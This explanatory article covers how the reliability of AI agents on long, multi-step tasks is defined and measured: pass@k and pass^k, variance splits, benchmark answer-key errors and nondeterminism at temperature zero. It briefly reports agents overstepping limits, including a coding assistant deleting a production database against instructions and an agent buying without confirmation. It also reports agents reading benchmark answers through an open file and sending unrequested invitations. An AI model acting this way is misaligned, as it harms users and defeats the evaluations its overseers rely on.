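# Reliability of AI agents on long, multi-step tasks

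## What does it mean for an agent to be reliable at a long task?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop: the model chooses an action, the software around it carries out the action and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops. Businesses use agents to edit code, manage databases and handle customer requests. An agent's reliability is, loosely, how far its user can count on it to do the job properly each time. Researchers study reliability separately from average test scores partly because agents that looked good in testing have later failed in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

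### The agent loop, with one bug as the example

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses this bug as a sample task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a request. The software puts the request into a prompt with instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the prompt to the model. The model either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

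To fix the login bug, the agent might search for the code that checks passwords, read that file, change a condition, run the tests, find that one still fails, and edit the file again. Each action, together with its result, is a step. The complete attempt is a run, and its full sequence of steps is its trajectory. The software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop is the scaffold. A test result always reflects both the model and the scaffold. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per test and warn that other scaffolds could give quite different reliability profiles.

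The agent's closing message is weak evidence of success. An agent may tell the customer that it has booked the flight, but Anthropic advises testers to check whether a reservation exists in the database. For the login bug, automatic tests submit an empty password and check that the system rejects it. Pass-or-fail scoring ignores partial progress. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) point out in *Beyond pass@1* that an agent that finishes eight of ten subtasks gets the same zero as one that finishes a single subtask. But it keeps the arithmetic simple, and average success rates are still the usual way to report an agent's performance.

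A chat assistant that answers one question goes through the model's part of this loop once. The person reads the answer, and a wrong answer usually does no harm until someone acts on it. An agent acts on its own earlier output. If it wrongly concludes at step 4 that a certain file handles logins, that conclusion stays in the prompt for later steps, and any edit based on it stays in the codebase. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user, which may exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Codex deals with this by replacing the history with a shorter version. A long task gives the agent more chances to make mistakes and more unfinished work to keep track of.

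Two runs of the same task can also differ for no reason visible to the user. The model draws its output from a probability distribution, and Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that tools and outside services add their own delays and errors. Models show some inconsistency even without an agent loop. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four related prompts. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

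### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable of a task if it can succeed at it, and reliable if it succeeds every time. An agent that has fixed a login bug once has shown that it can fix that bug, but a developer who plans to give it fifty similar bugs and leave it unsupervised needs to know whether it will fix all of them.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses three runs of each model on each task to distinguish capability failures from reliability failures. Three failures count as a capability failure, and a mix of successes and failures counts as a reliability failure. The rule is sensible but coarse, because three runs is a small sample. An agent with an 80% chance of success passes all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so the rule would often group it with agents that always succeed.

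Researchers also use the term "capability" in different ways. Khanal and colleagues equate it with success on a single attempt. On Princeton's dashboard for the study by Rabanser and colleagues, it means pass@k, the chance that at least one of several runs succeeds. The choice matters because the success rate on a single attempt mixes capability with reliability. A low rate may come from tasks the agent cannot do or from tasks it does only sometimes.

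Engineers classically define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet fit agents, because nobody has specified the range of demands an agent will meet or the conditions it will work under. They also argue that failure is ambiguous, because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. They instead propose four measurable dimensions of reliability, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

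Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. An airline agent that approves an identical refund request on three attempts out of five is inconsistent. Robustness means coping when conditions change. When a search service returns an error, a robust agent retries, while a brittle one might report that there were no results. Predictability is how well the agent can predict its own failures. A predictable agent that states 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. The last dimension, which they call safety in a narrow sense, means limiting the harm that failures cause. Two file-management agents may both succeed at 80% of their tasks, but one fails by misnaming folders and the other by permanently deleting shared documents.

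Consistency is the dimension that repeated runs measure most directly, but it is of little use on its own, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Users want a high success rate that holds from run to run.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a separate notion of reliability is needed because current agents are far from never failing on realistic tests, though they grant that an agent that never failed would be reliable by default. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language account of the study, says reliability stops being an issue for high-stakes autonomous work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% success. At 99.9%, a service that handles a thousand requests a day still fails about once a day. Failures matter less when someone checks the work. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can tolerate an assistant that is wrong one time in ten, but the same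 error rate could rule out an agent that issues refunds unattended.

### The variance of a yes-or-no outcome

Variance is the standard measure of how much a quantity spreads around its average. It has a simple form for a run that either succeeds or fails.

Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the chance that this agent succeeds at this task. The average score over many runs is then p. A success lies 1 − p away from that average and occurs with probability p. A failure lies p away and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance is the average of the squared distances:

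p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This variance is zero when p = 0 or p = 1, because an agent that always fails or always succeeds gives the same result every time. It reaches its maximum, 0.25, at p = 0.5 and is symmetrical around that point, so an agent that succeeds one time in ten has the same variance, 0.09, as one that succeeds nine times in ten. Rabanser and colleagues scale their consistency score against this maximum, so an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0 and one that always gives the same result scores 1.

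### Two agents that both score 50%

The formula concerns one agent on one task. A benchmark has many tasks, and there an average can hide two quite different situations.

Two hypothetical agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A always succeeds on 50 and always fails on the other 50. Agent B has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, independently in each run. After one run per task, their scores look alike, because A has completed exactly 50 tasks and B has completed about 50, give or take five or so.

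If we run the whole test eight times, A completes the same 50 tasks every time. B's chance of completing a given task in all eight runs is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256 (about 0.4%). On a test of 100 tasks, there will most likely be no task that B completes every time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Expected share of tasks with eight successes in eight runs | 50% | 0.4% |
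| Expected share of tasks with at least one success in eight runs | 50% | 99.6% |
| Between-task variance | 0.25 | 0 |
| Run-to-run variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Between-task variance is how much an agent's success rate differs from task to task. It is as large as possible for A, which has a 100% success rate on half the tasks and 0% on the rest, and zero for B, which has a 50% success rate on every task. Run-to-run variance is how much outcomes differ when an agent repeats the same task, averaged here over the tasks. It is zero for A, which always gets the same result on a given task, and p(1 − p) = 0.25 for B, where p is its success rate on each task.

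The totals agree because the two agents have the same average score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the law of total variance to tests of language models, which states that total variance equals the variance between questions plus the average variance between answers to the same question. When scores are 0 or 1, the total depends only on the average score, so any agent with a 50% average has a total of 0.25, regardless of how much comes from each part. One run per task shows the total but not the split, so a tester has to repeat tasks to find out whether an agent resembles A or B.

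Real agents fall in between. Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate this with two evaluations in which an agent scores 73%. Differences between tasks account for 66% of the variance in one and 30% in the other. The total variance at a 73% score is about 0.20, so run-to-run variance would be roughly 0.07 in the first and 0.14 in the second.

An agent like B is easy to miss because chance successes and failures largely cancel out over many tasks. Its overall score moves by only a few points from one run of the test to the next, even though every outcome is a coin flip. For this reason, *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, reports the spread of the overall score separately from the spread within tasks. With the tasks held fixed, the 95% interval for the overall score of Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, in the Claude Code scaffold, ran only from 0.305 to 0.326. That interval describes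 the average over all the tasks, so it offers little assurance to a user with one design problem.

Rabanser and colleagues prefer agents like A because their failures fall on a fixed set of tasks, so developers can find and debug the failures or route those tasks to a person. That seems right for unattended work. But B has an advantage when attempts are cheap and there is a dependable way to check the results, as with the login bug and its tests. A developer can rerun B until the tests pass, but rerunning A won't help with the tasks it cannot do.

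### The claim that capability brings variance

Several recent studies have suggested that more capable agents also give more variable results. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so, and suggested that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Khanal and colleagues go further and call a sharp rise in variance on long tasks a "capability signature." If the claim is true in the plainest sense, buying a better model could mean getting less predictable work. The difficulty is that "variance" stands for different quantities in different studies:

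- Run-to-run variance in success. The same agent repeats the same task, and sometimes it passes and sometimes it fails. This is what most users would take the claim to mean.
- Between-task variance. The measure in Khanal and colleagues is the variance of success rates across long tasks divided by the same variance across short tasks. On long tasks like those in the example, agent A would have the maximum variance by this definition even though it never changes its behavior.
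- The inconsistent share of an agent's errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split error into a systematic part, where the model keeps making the same mistake, and a part that changes from run to run. They then report the changing part as a fraction of the whole. The fraction can rise while the variance itself falls. If total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10 and the changing part drops from 0.10 to 0.06, the share goes up from 25% to 60%.
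- Variation in the trajectory. Two successful runs may take different steps, or the same steps in another order. This is a nuisance for anyone who has to audit the work, but the result can be equally good.
- Variation in cost. Princeton's dashboard shows large differences in computing use between runs of the same task, which matters for budgets even when every run succeeds.
- Variation in the overall score when someone repeats an entire benchmark. This depends heavily on how many tasks the benchmark contains.

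"More capable" is nearly as loose. It can mean a larger model from the same family, a newer release, or a higher score on the test in question. The last meaning adds a complication, because the success rate p on a task determines the run-to-run variance, p(1 − p), so the two cannot vary independently.

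## How is reliability measured?

Suppose a coding agent attempts the login bug ten times, each time from a fresh copy of the code, and fixes it seven times. Three common ways of scoring these results give 70%, 99% and 29%.

### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Testers calculate these measures for each task in a test, then average them across tasks. The measures are identical when k = 1, so some leaderboards write pass^1 where others write pass@1.

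Pass@k suits a developer who can check every attempt with the login tests, because only one fix has to work. An airline whose agent gets the same refund request from k customers needs pass^k, because the agent must handle all k correctly.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The tester doesn't know p, only that c of n runs succeeded. Substituting c/n for p overestimates pass^k on average when k is above 1, because an overestimate of p raises the kth power more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. With k = 2, the average excess is p(1 − p)/n. The same substitution underestimates pass@k on average.

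Unbiased estimators count groups of runs instead. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, average these two formulas over all the tasks in a test:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. Any group of k runs from the n is as fair a sample as any other, so the tester can calculate the share of all such groups that contain at least one success, or only successes.

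For the login bug, n = 10, c = 7 and k = 3. The ten runs can form C(10, 3) = 120 different groups of three. Of these, C(7, 3) = 35 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%. Only one group, the three failed runs, contains no success, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%. The shortcut would have given 34.3% and 97.3%.

The estimators need at least k runs per task, and they are crude with exactly k runs. With three runs, for example, the estimate of pass^3 for a single task can only be 0 or 1.

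### Why pass^k is not pass@1 to the power k

On a single task with success rate p, pass^k is p^k. Over a set of tasks, it is the average of p^k, which is larger than the kth power of the average p unless p is the same for every task. Agents A and B from the previous section are the extreme cases. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but A's pass^8 is 50% and B's is 0.4%.

For k = 2 the gap has an exact meaning. The average of p² equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p across tasks, so:

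between-task variance = pass^2 − (pass@1)²

run-to-run variance = pass@1 − pass^2

Run-to-run variance is p(1 − p) = p − p², averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's chance of success on a given task. The average of p is pass@1 and the average of p² is pass^2, so run-to-run variance equals pass@1 minus pass^2. If a test's results include both scores, readers can calculate how much of the total variance is run-to-run and how much comes from differences between tasks.

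Measured pass^k is usually far higher than pass@1 raised to the kth power. Devstral-2, an open-weight coding model that Bjarnason and his coauthors tested on 500 software issues, had a pass@1 of 63.5%. The fifth power of that is 10%, but its measured pass^5 was 49.1%. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use in commercial software products, the best model, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.8% over three runs per task. If every task were equally hard, its pass^3 would be 40%, but it was 58.8%.

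Kimi-K3's pass@3 was 87.6%. Because each task was run exactly three times, these figures mean that it succeeded in all three runs on 58.8% of tasks, in none on 12.4%, and in one or two on the remaining 28.8%. The unbiased estimate of p(1 − p) for each task in that last group is 1/3, so run-to-run variance averages 0.288/3, or about 0.096, across all tasks. That is about half the total variance of 0.193 at a 73.8% score, which puts Kimi-K3 about halfway between agents A and B.

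The kth power of pass@1 is the chance that an agent completes k different tasks picked at random, with one run at each. A company can use it to estimate the chance that its agent will complete ten unrelated requests, but if the same request comes in ten times, the company should use pass^10 for that request.

### τ-bench and its successors

Yao, Shinn, Razavi and Narasimhan introduced pass^k in 2024 as part of τ-bench, a test in which the agent works in customer service for an airline or an online shop. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written company policy and use tools to look up and change records. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the best models available, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the shop tasks and about 35% on the airline tasks. Its chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a shop task (pass^8) was only about 25%. If it had a 61%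 chance of success on every shop task, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

Sierra, the company that maintains the test, followed it with τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. Frontier models routinely score above 80% on single runs of the older airline, shop and telecom tasks, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, published in May 2026. On its *τ²-Bench* leaderboard, OpenRouter now uses the airline tasks mainly to compare the companies that host a given model, because most models pass too many of the tasks for the scores to show much about capability.

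The newer banking tasks are harder. The agent must find the right procedures among 698 internal documents and carry them out, which takes an average of 9.5 tool calls per task and as many as 33. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Dividing pass^4 by pass^1 gives the chance that, after one run at a task succeeds, three more will too. This rose from 36% to 55%. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard with an average score of 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Pass^4 can't be calculated from these averages.

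### The Princeton metrics

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that pass^k measures only consistency under fixed conditions. Rabanser and colleagues' four dimensions of reliability, described earlier, break down into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. The table shows simplified calculations for these metrics and GPT-5.2's scores from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. The model succeeded in 60.3% of its runs on that benchmark.

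| Metric | Calculation | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)² | 0.80 |
| Trajectory consistency (action mix) | 1 minus the average difference in action frequencies between runs | 0.86 |
| Trajectory consistency (order) | 1 minus the average edit distance between action sequences | 0.75 |
| Resource consistency | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of resource use divided by its mean | 0.81 |
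| Fault robustness | Success rate with tool failures ÷ normal success rate | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | Success rate with altered data formats and tool names ÷ normal success rate | 0.89 |
| Prompt robustness | Success rate with reworded instructions ÷ normal success rate | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate | 0.73 |
| Discrimination | Chance that a successful run has higher stated confidence than a failed one | 0.57 |
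| Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (0 or 1) | 0.70 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation | 0.95 |
| Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, where there are any | 0.38 |

The Princeton team measures **outcome consistency** by running every task five times. A task with five matching results scores 1, a 4–1 split scores 0.36 and a 3–2 split scores 0.04. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so a less accurate agent can score higher than a more accurate one. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80, while an agent that succeeds 50.3% of the time scores 0.55.

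Outcome consistency seems to depend on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. It is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. This average is always at least as high as the value of (2p − 1)² at the agent's average success rate, so an agent that averages 16.7% must score at least 0.44, while the minimum at 50% is 0. Comparisons are therefore fair only between agents of similar accuracy. When success rates are known exactly, outcome consistency equals 1 − 4(pass@1 − pass^2), so it adds no information to those two figures.

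The number of runs also affects the score. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its expected score is 0.2. An early version of the metric scored too low instead, giving 0 to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result. Princeton corrected the formula after four readers reported the mistake, so the preprint's consistency figures aren't comparable with the current ones.

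**Trajectory and resource consistency.** Suppose one attempt to fix the login bug follows the order search, read, edit, test, and another follows read, search, edit, test. The mix of actions is the same, so the action-mix score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements out of four actions, so the order score is 0.5. An agent that knows several ways to do a task may cope better with obstacles, so Rabanser and colleagues let users leave trajectory consistency out. Resource consistency measures how much quantities such as cost, time and the number of tool calls vary between runs. GPT-5.2's score of 0.81 corresponds to a typical spread of about 21% of the mean.

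**Robustness.** The Princeton team tests robustness to faults by making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and robustness to wording by having a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction. GPT-5.2's prompt robustness of 0.87 corresponds to its success rate falling from 60.3% to about 53% when instructions are reworded. These ratios compare total successes, so if rewording makes an agent fail five tasks it had passed and pass five it had failed, its prompt robustness is still 1.

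**Predictability.** After each run, the testers ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone decide which jobs a person should check. A separate metric, discrimination, therefore measures how well the agent's confidence distinguishes successes from failures. Guessing would score 0.5, and GPT-5.2 scores 0.57. The Brier score, reported here so that higher is better, combines calibration and discrimination. GPT-5.2's confidence ratings scored 0.70, lower than the 0.76 it would have scored by always stating 60%.

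To measure safety, a language model reads each run and flags violations, such as changing a booking without authorization or charging the wrong amount. The worst violation in a task is weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. GPT-5.2 broke a rule in about 5% of cases, with an average weight of 0.625, between medium and high. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.051 × 0.625 = 0.97, which looks reassuring even though its violations tend to be fairly serious. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters.

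The overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness, with predictability measured by the Brier score alone. GPT-5.2 scores 0.81. This is not a probability, so it doesn't mean that the agent completes the task correctly 81% of the time.

### Partial credit

Pass-or-fail scoring ignores partial progress. The simplest alternative is to score the share of a task's objectives that the agent completed. Artificial Analysis does this in AutomationBench-AA, a test of workflows in business software, as long as the agent violates no guardrails. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) also gives credit for the agent's process. For each of its 191 tasks, people mapped out the evidence that an agent might legitimately need. A tool call counts as effective if it obtains some of that evidence or prepares for a call that does.

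Partial credit helps developers see where runs fail. It is also usually less noisy than pass-or-fail scoring, because a score between 0 and 1 with average m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), which is the variance of a pass-or-fail score with the same average.

Partial credit can hide whether an agent ever finishes the job. For example, on tasks with five objectives, one agent might complete four in every run, while another completes all five in 80% of its runs and none in the rest. Both have a partial-credit score of 80%, but the first has a pass@1 of 0% and the second has a pass@1 of 80%. If the objective the first agent misses is always sending the customer's refund, that agent is consistent but useless unless someone else completes its work.

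The choice of scoring should depend on whether unfinished work is useful, as a half-written report often is. *E-Bench* requires the exact final state and gives no partial credit, which suits agents that change live product data, where a partial change can be worse than none. Artificial Analysis applies a stricter rule to legal work in its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, giving no credit to a document that contains a material fabrication, even if it meets every criterion.

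An agent can also get full marks on a task while doing something it wasn't authorized to do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) looks for these side effects. In one of its scenarios, the user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11am, and the risk is that the agent also sends outside partners new invitations that nobody requested. A checker that looks only at the meeting time would pass that run.

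### How many runs, and how many tasks?

If an agent attempts one task n times and succeeds in a fraction p of the runs, the standard error of its measured success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With seven successes in ten runs, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The tester would need 84 runs to reduce the standard error to 5 points.

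High reliability takes many runs to demonstrate. Five successes in five runs are weak evidence of it, because an agent with a 55% success rate would achieve that about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a thousand runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A suite of tasks has two sources of error. If B is the between-task variance, W is the run-to-run variance, and the test has T tasks with K runs each, then:

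standard error = √(B/T + W/(TK))

This applies when the tasks are a sample from some wider class of work, such as all the requests that an airline might get. More runs per task shrink only the W term. The B term shrinks only with more tasks. If the tester cares solely about the tasks in the test, B drops out. Here are the results for an agent with Kimi-K3's variances, B = 0.097 and W = 0.096:

| Tasks × runs per task | Total runs | Standard error, same tasks | Standard error, wider class of tasks |
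|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 100 × 3 | 300 | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |

With 100 tasks, the average for the wider class of tasks would have a standard error of 3.1 points even after an unlimited number of runs. One run at each of 300 tasks gives a more precise average than ten runs at each of 100, with less than a third as many runs. But single runs can't show how consistent the agent is, so a tester who wants to measure both the average and consistency well needs many tasks and at least a few runs at each.

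Ruby on Rails (2026), the web programming project, ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks. The model succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs (92%). Three of the five failures were on one task, and it solved each of the other 20 at least once. The standard error of the success rate is 3.4 percentage points if the 63 runs are treated as independent, but 5 to 6 points if the 21 tasks are treated as the sample. The larger figure is more appropriate for estimating how the model would do on other Rails work. The previous version, Claude Fable 5, succeeded in 57 runs, and a difference of one run is too small to show which model is more reliable.

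Tasks may not be independent either. *Task Success Is Not Enough* has 201 tasks, but they are built from 47 templates by changing the names, data and wording. If an agent falls for the trap in one version, it may well fall for it in the others. The statistical analysis therefore resamples whole templates, and the effective sample size could be much closer to 47 than to 201.

Repeated runs are most useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many repeats this takes on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues. Given the typical noise in their data, testers need about nine repeats of the whole test per agent to detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. (This assumes the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.) Even then, the result only shows which agent is better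 on those 500 issues.

Some leaderboards now routinely repeat tasks. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, runs each agent five times on every task and reports a margin of error. In mid-2026 its top two entries were effectively tied, at 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0.

### Faulty answer keys

Adding more runs or tasks won't help if the checker is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues reported in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench had errors, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

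*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a typical case from τ²-bench. The customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of any others. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. It also takes all five expected actions and leaves the database in the right state. The official checker fails the agent because its reply doesn't contain the number 1628, a total that includes the reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

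Removing faulty tasks can change scores substantially. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% on the original airline tasks and 71.8% on the clean ones. If nothing else differed between the two evaluations, it must have scored only about 32% on the faulty tasks. Its predictability rose from 0.56 to 0.78, because an agent looks overconfident when it solves a task and reports high confidence but is marked wrong.

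Consistency scores are a poor guide to errors in a test's tasks and answer keys. If a key is wrong, an agent that gives the right answer in every run is marked as failing every time. Its outcome consistency is perfect, so its failures look like a fixed gap in ability. Ambiguous instructions can instead make an agent look erratic, because it may guess the intended meaning in some runs but not in others. In the Princeton study, removing the faulty tasks did not reliably raise consistency. Even a few errors make very reliable agents hard to measure. If 2% of keys reject correct work, a perfect agent scores 98% and looks like one that fails 2% of the time.

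Checkers also pass runs that they should fail. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench and its successor and found 24 airline tasks (a separate count from the 24 above) where the correct solution makes no change to the database. On these tasks, the checker cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing, so an idle agent would have a pass^k of 100% for any k. In Princeton's own tests on GAIA, a set of research and web-browsing questions, agents could access the answers in three ways, including through a file in a folder open to them. Princeton closed these loopholes and added a missing software component, without which agents had failed every task with an Excel file.

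People or models have to read the runs to find errors in a test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares two manual reviews of the τ-bench airline tasks with automated reviews by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received the transcript of a failed run, the company policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the test was at fault. They were told to stop if the run had passed, so this method can catch answer keys that reject correct work but not checkers that pass an agent for doing nothing. For its *𝜏³-Bench* release, Sierra corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks, drawing on an audit by Amazon and fixes from Anthropic and others. An agent's score on those tasks can therefore change between versions of the test even if its behavior stays the same.

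## How much do identical runs differ, and where does the difference begin?

Bjarnason and colleagues made the most detailed measurements so far, on coding agents. They gave the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified to three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training for agent work; and the much larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two settings of randomness. Each of the twelve configurations went through the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

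### How far the results move

Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had the widest range, from 60.6% to 66.6%. Because of this spread, testers need many repeated runs to confirm a small improvement.

An agent's overall score varies much less between identical runs than its results on individual issues. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In an average group of five runs, it solved 52.9% of the issues at least once and 15.5% every time, so it solved 37.4% in some runs but not others. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, that share was 27.1%.

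Chance variation on individual tasks is enough to explain how much the overall scores varied between runs. A task with a 4–1 split has an estimated run-to-run variance of 0.2, and one with a 3–2 split has 0.3. If 37.4% of tasks are mixed, the average variance over all tasks is between 0.075 and 0.112. Dividing by 500 tasks and taking the square root gives an expected standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points. The same calculation for Devstral-2 gives 1.0 to 1.3 points, and the observed standard deviation was 1.1. The ten repeats showed no sign that these agents did better or worse across the whole benchmark on some runs than on others.

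The scaffold made a large difference. With randomness set to zero, Devstral-2 solved an average of 35.4% of issues per run in the R2E-Gym scaffold, but it solved about 60% at least once in five runs. In the nano-agent scaffold, it solved an average of 63.8% per run. R2E-Gym seems to have reduced the model's reliability more than its ability to solve the issues.

Desktop work shows a wider gap still. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used OSWorld, a test in which agents operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. OpenAI's GPT-5, in a scaffold called Agent S3, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten. So it never solved 22% of the tasks, and it both succeeded and failed on the other 42%. (Ten runs have more chances to disagree than five, so this 42% isn't directly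 comparable with the coding figures.)

### Why temperature zero doesn't make runs identical

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 1 the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which in theory gives the same text every time.

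In practice, setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make runs identical. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered it from the recommended values to 0, the standard deviation of the overall score rose in four of the six pairings of model and scaffold and stayed the same in the other two. The increases may be due to chance, since ten repeats give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but there is no sign of the expected fall to zero. The change also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's hardly moved.

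*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 technical article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why identical requests can produce slightly different probabilities. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server divides up the arithmetic and therefore the order of the additions. As a result, a user's probabilities can change when other people's traffic changes.

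Most of these differences are far too small to affect the output. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

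He then replaced the server's arithmetic routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since removing the suspected cause eliminated the differences between texts. It also counts against a common view that the randomness comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. The fix slows the server, and in a trial with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

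Yuan, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the number and version of the graphics processors, like batch size, changed the output at temperature 0. The problem was worst in reasoning models, which write a long train of thought before they answer, so an early rounding difference has more text to affect.

### From one token to a different result

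In one task from the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent has to make a small addition to Django, a web programming framework, so that programmers can loop directly over the pages of a list. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice at temperature 0, and the two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

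The different wording led to different commands. The first run guessed which file it needed and searched only there, while the second searched the whole directory. The scaffold added each command's output to the prompt, so from then on the model had different information in each run. The first run inserted the new code in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed. The second looked at more of the surrounding code, found the right place and succeeded.

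Identical runs usually diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 with the recommended temperature and at token 56 with temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 9 and 32. Temperature 0 delayed the divergence by only a few dozen tokens, and for both models the median pair still diverged within about the first 1% of the trajectory.

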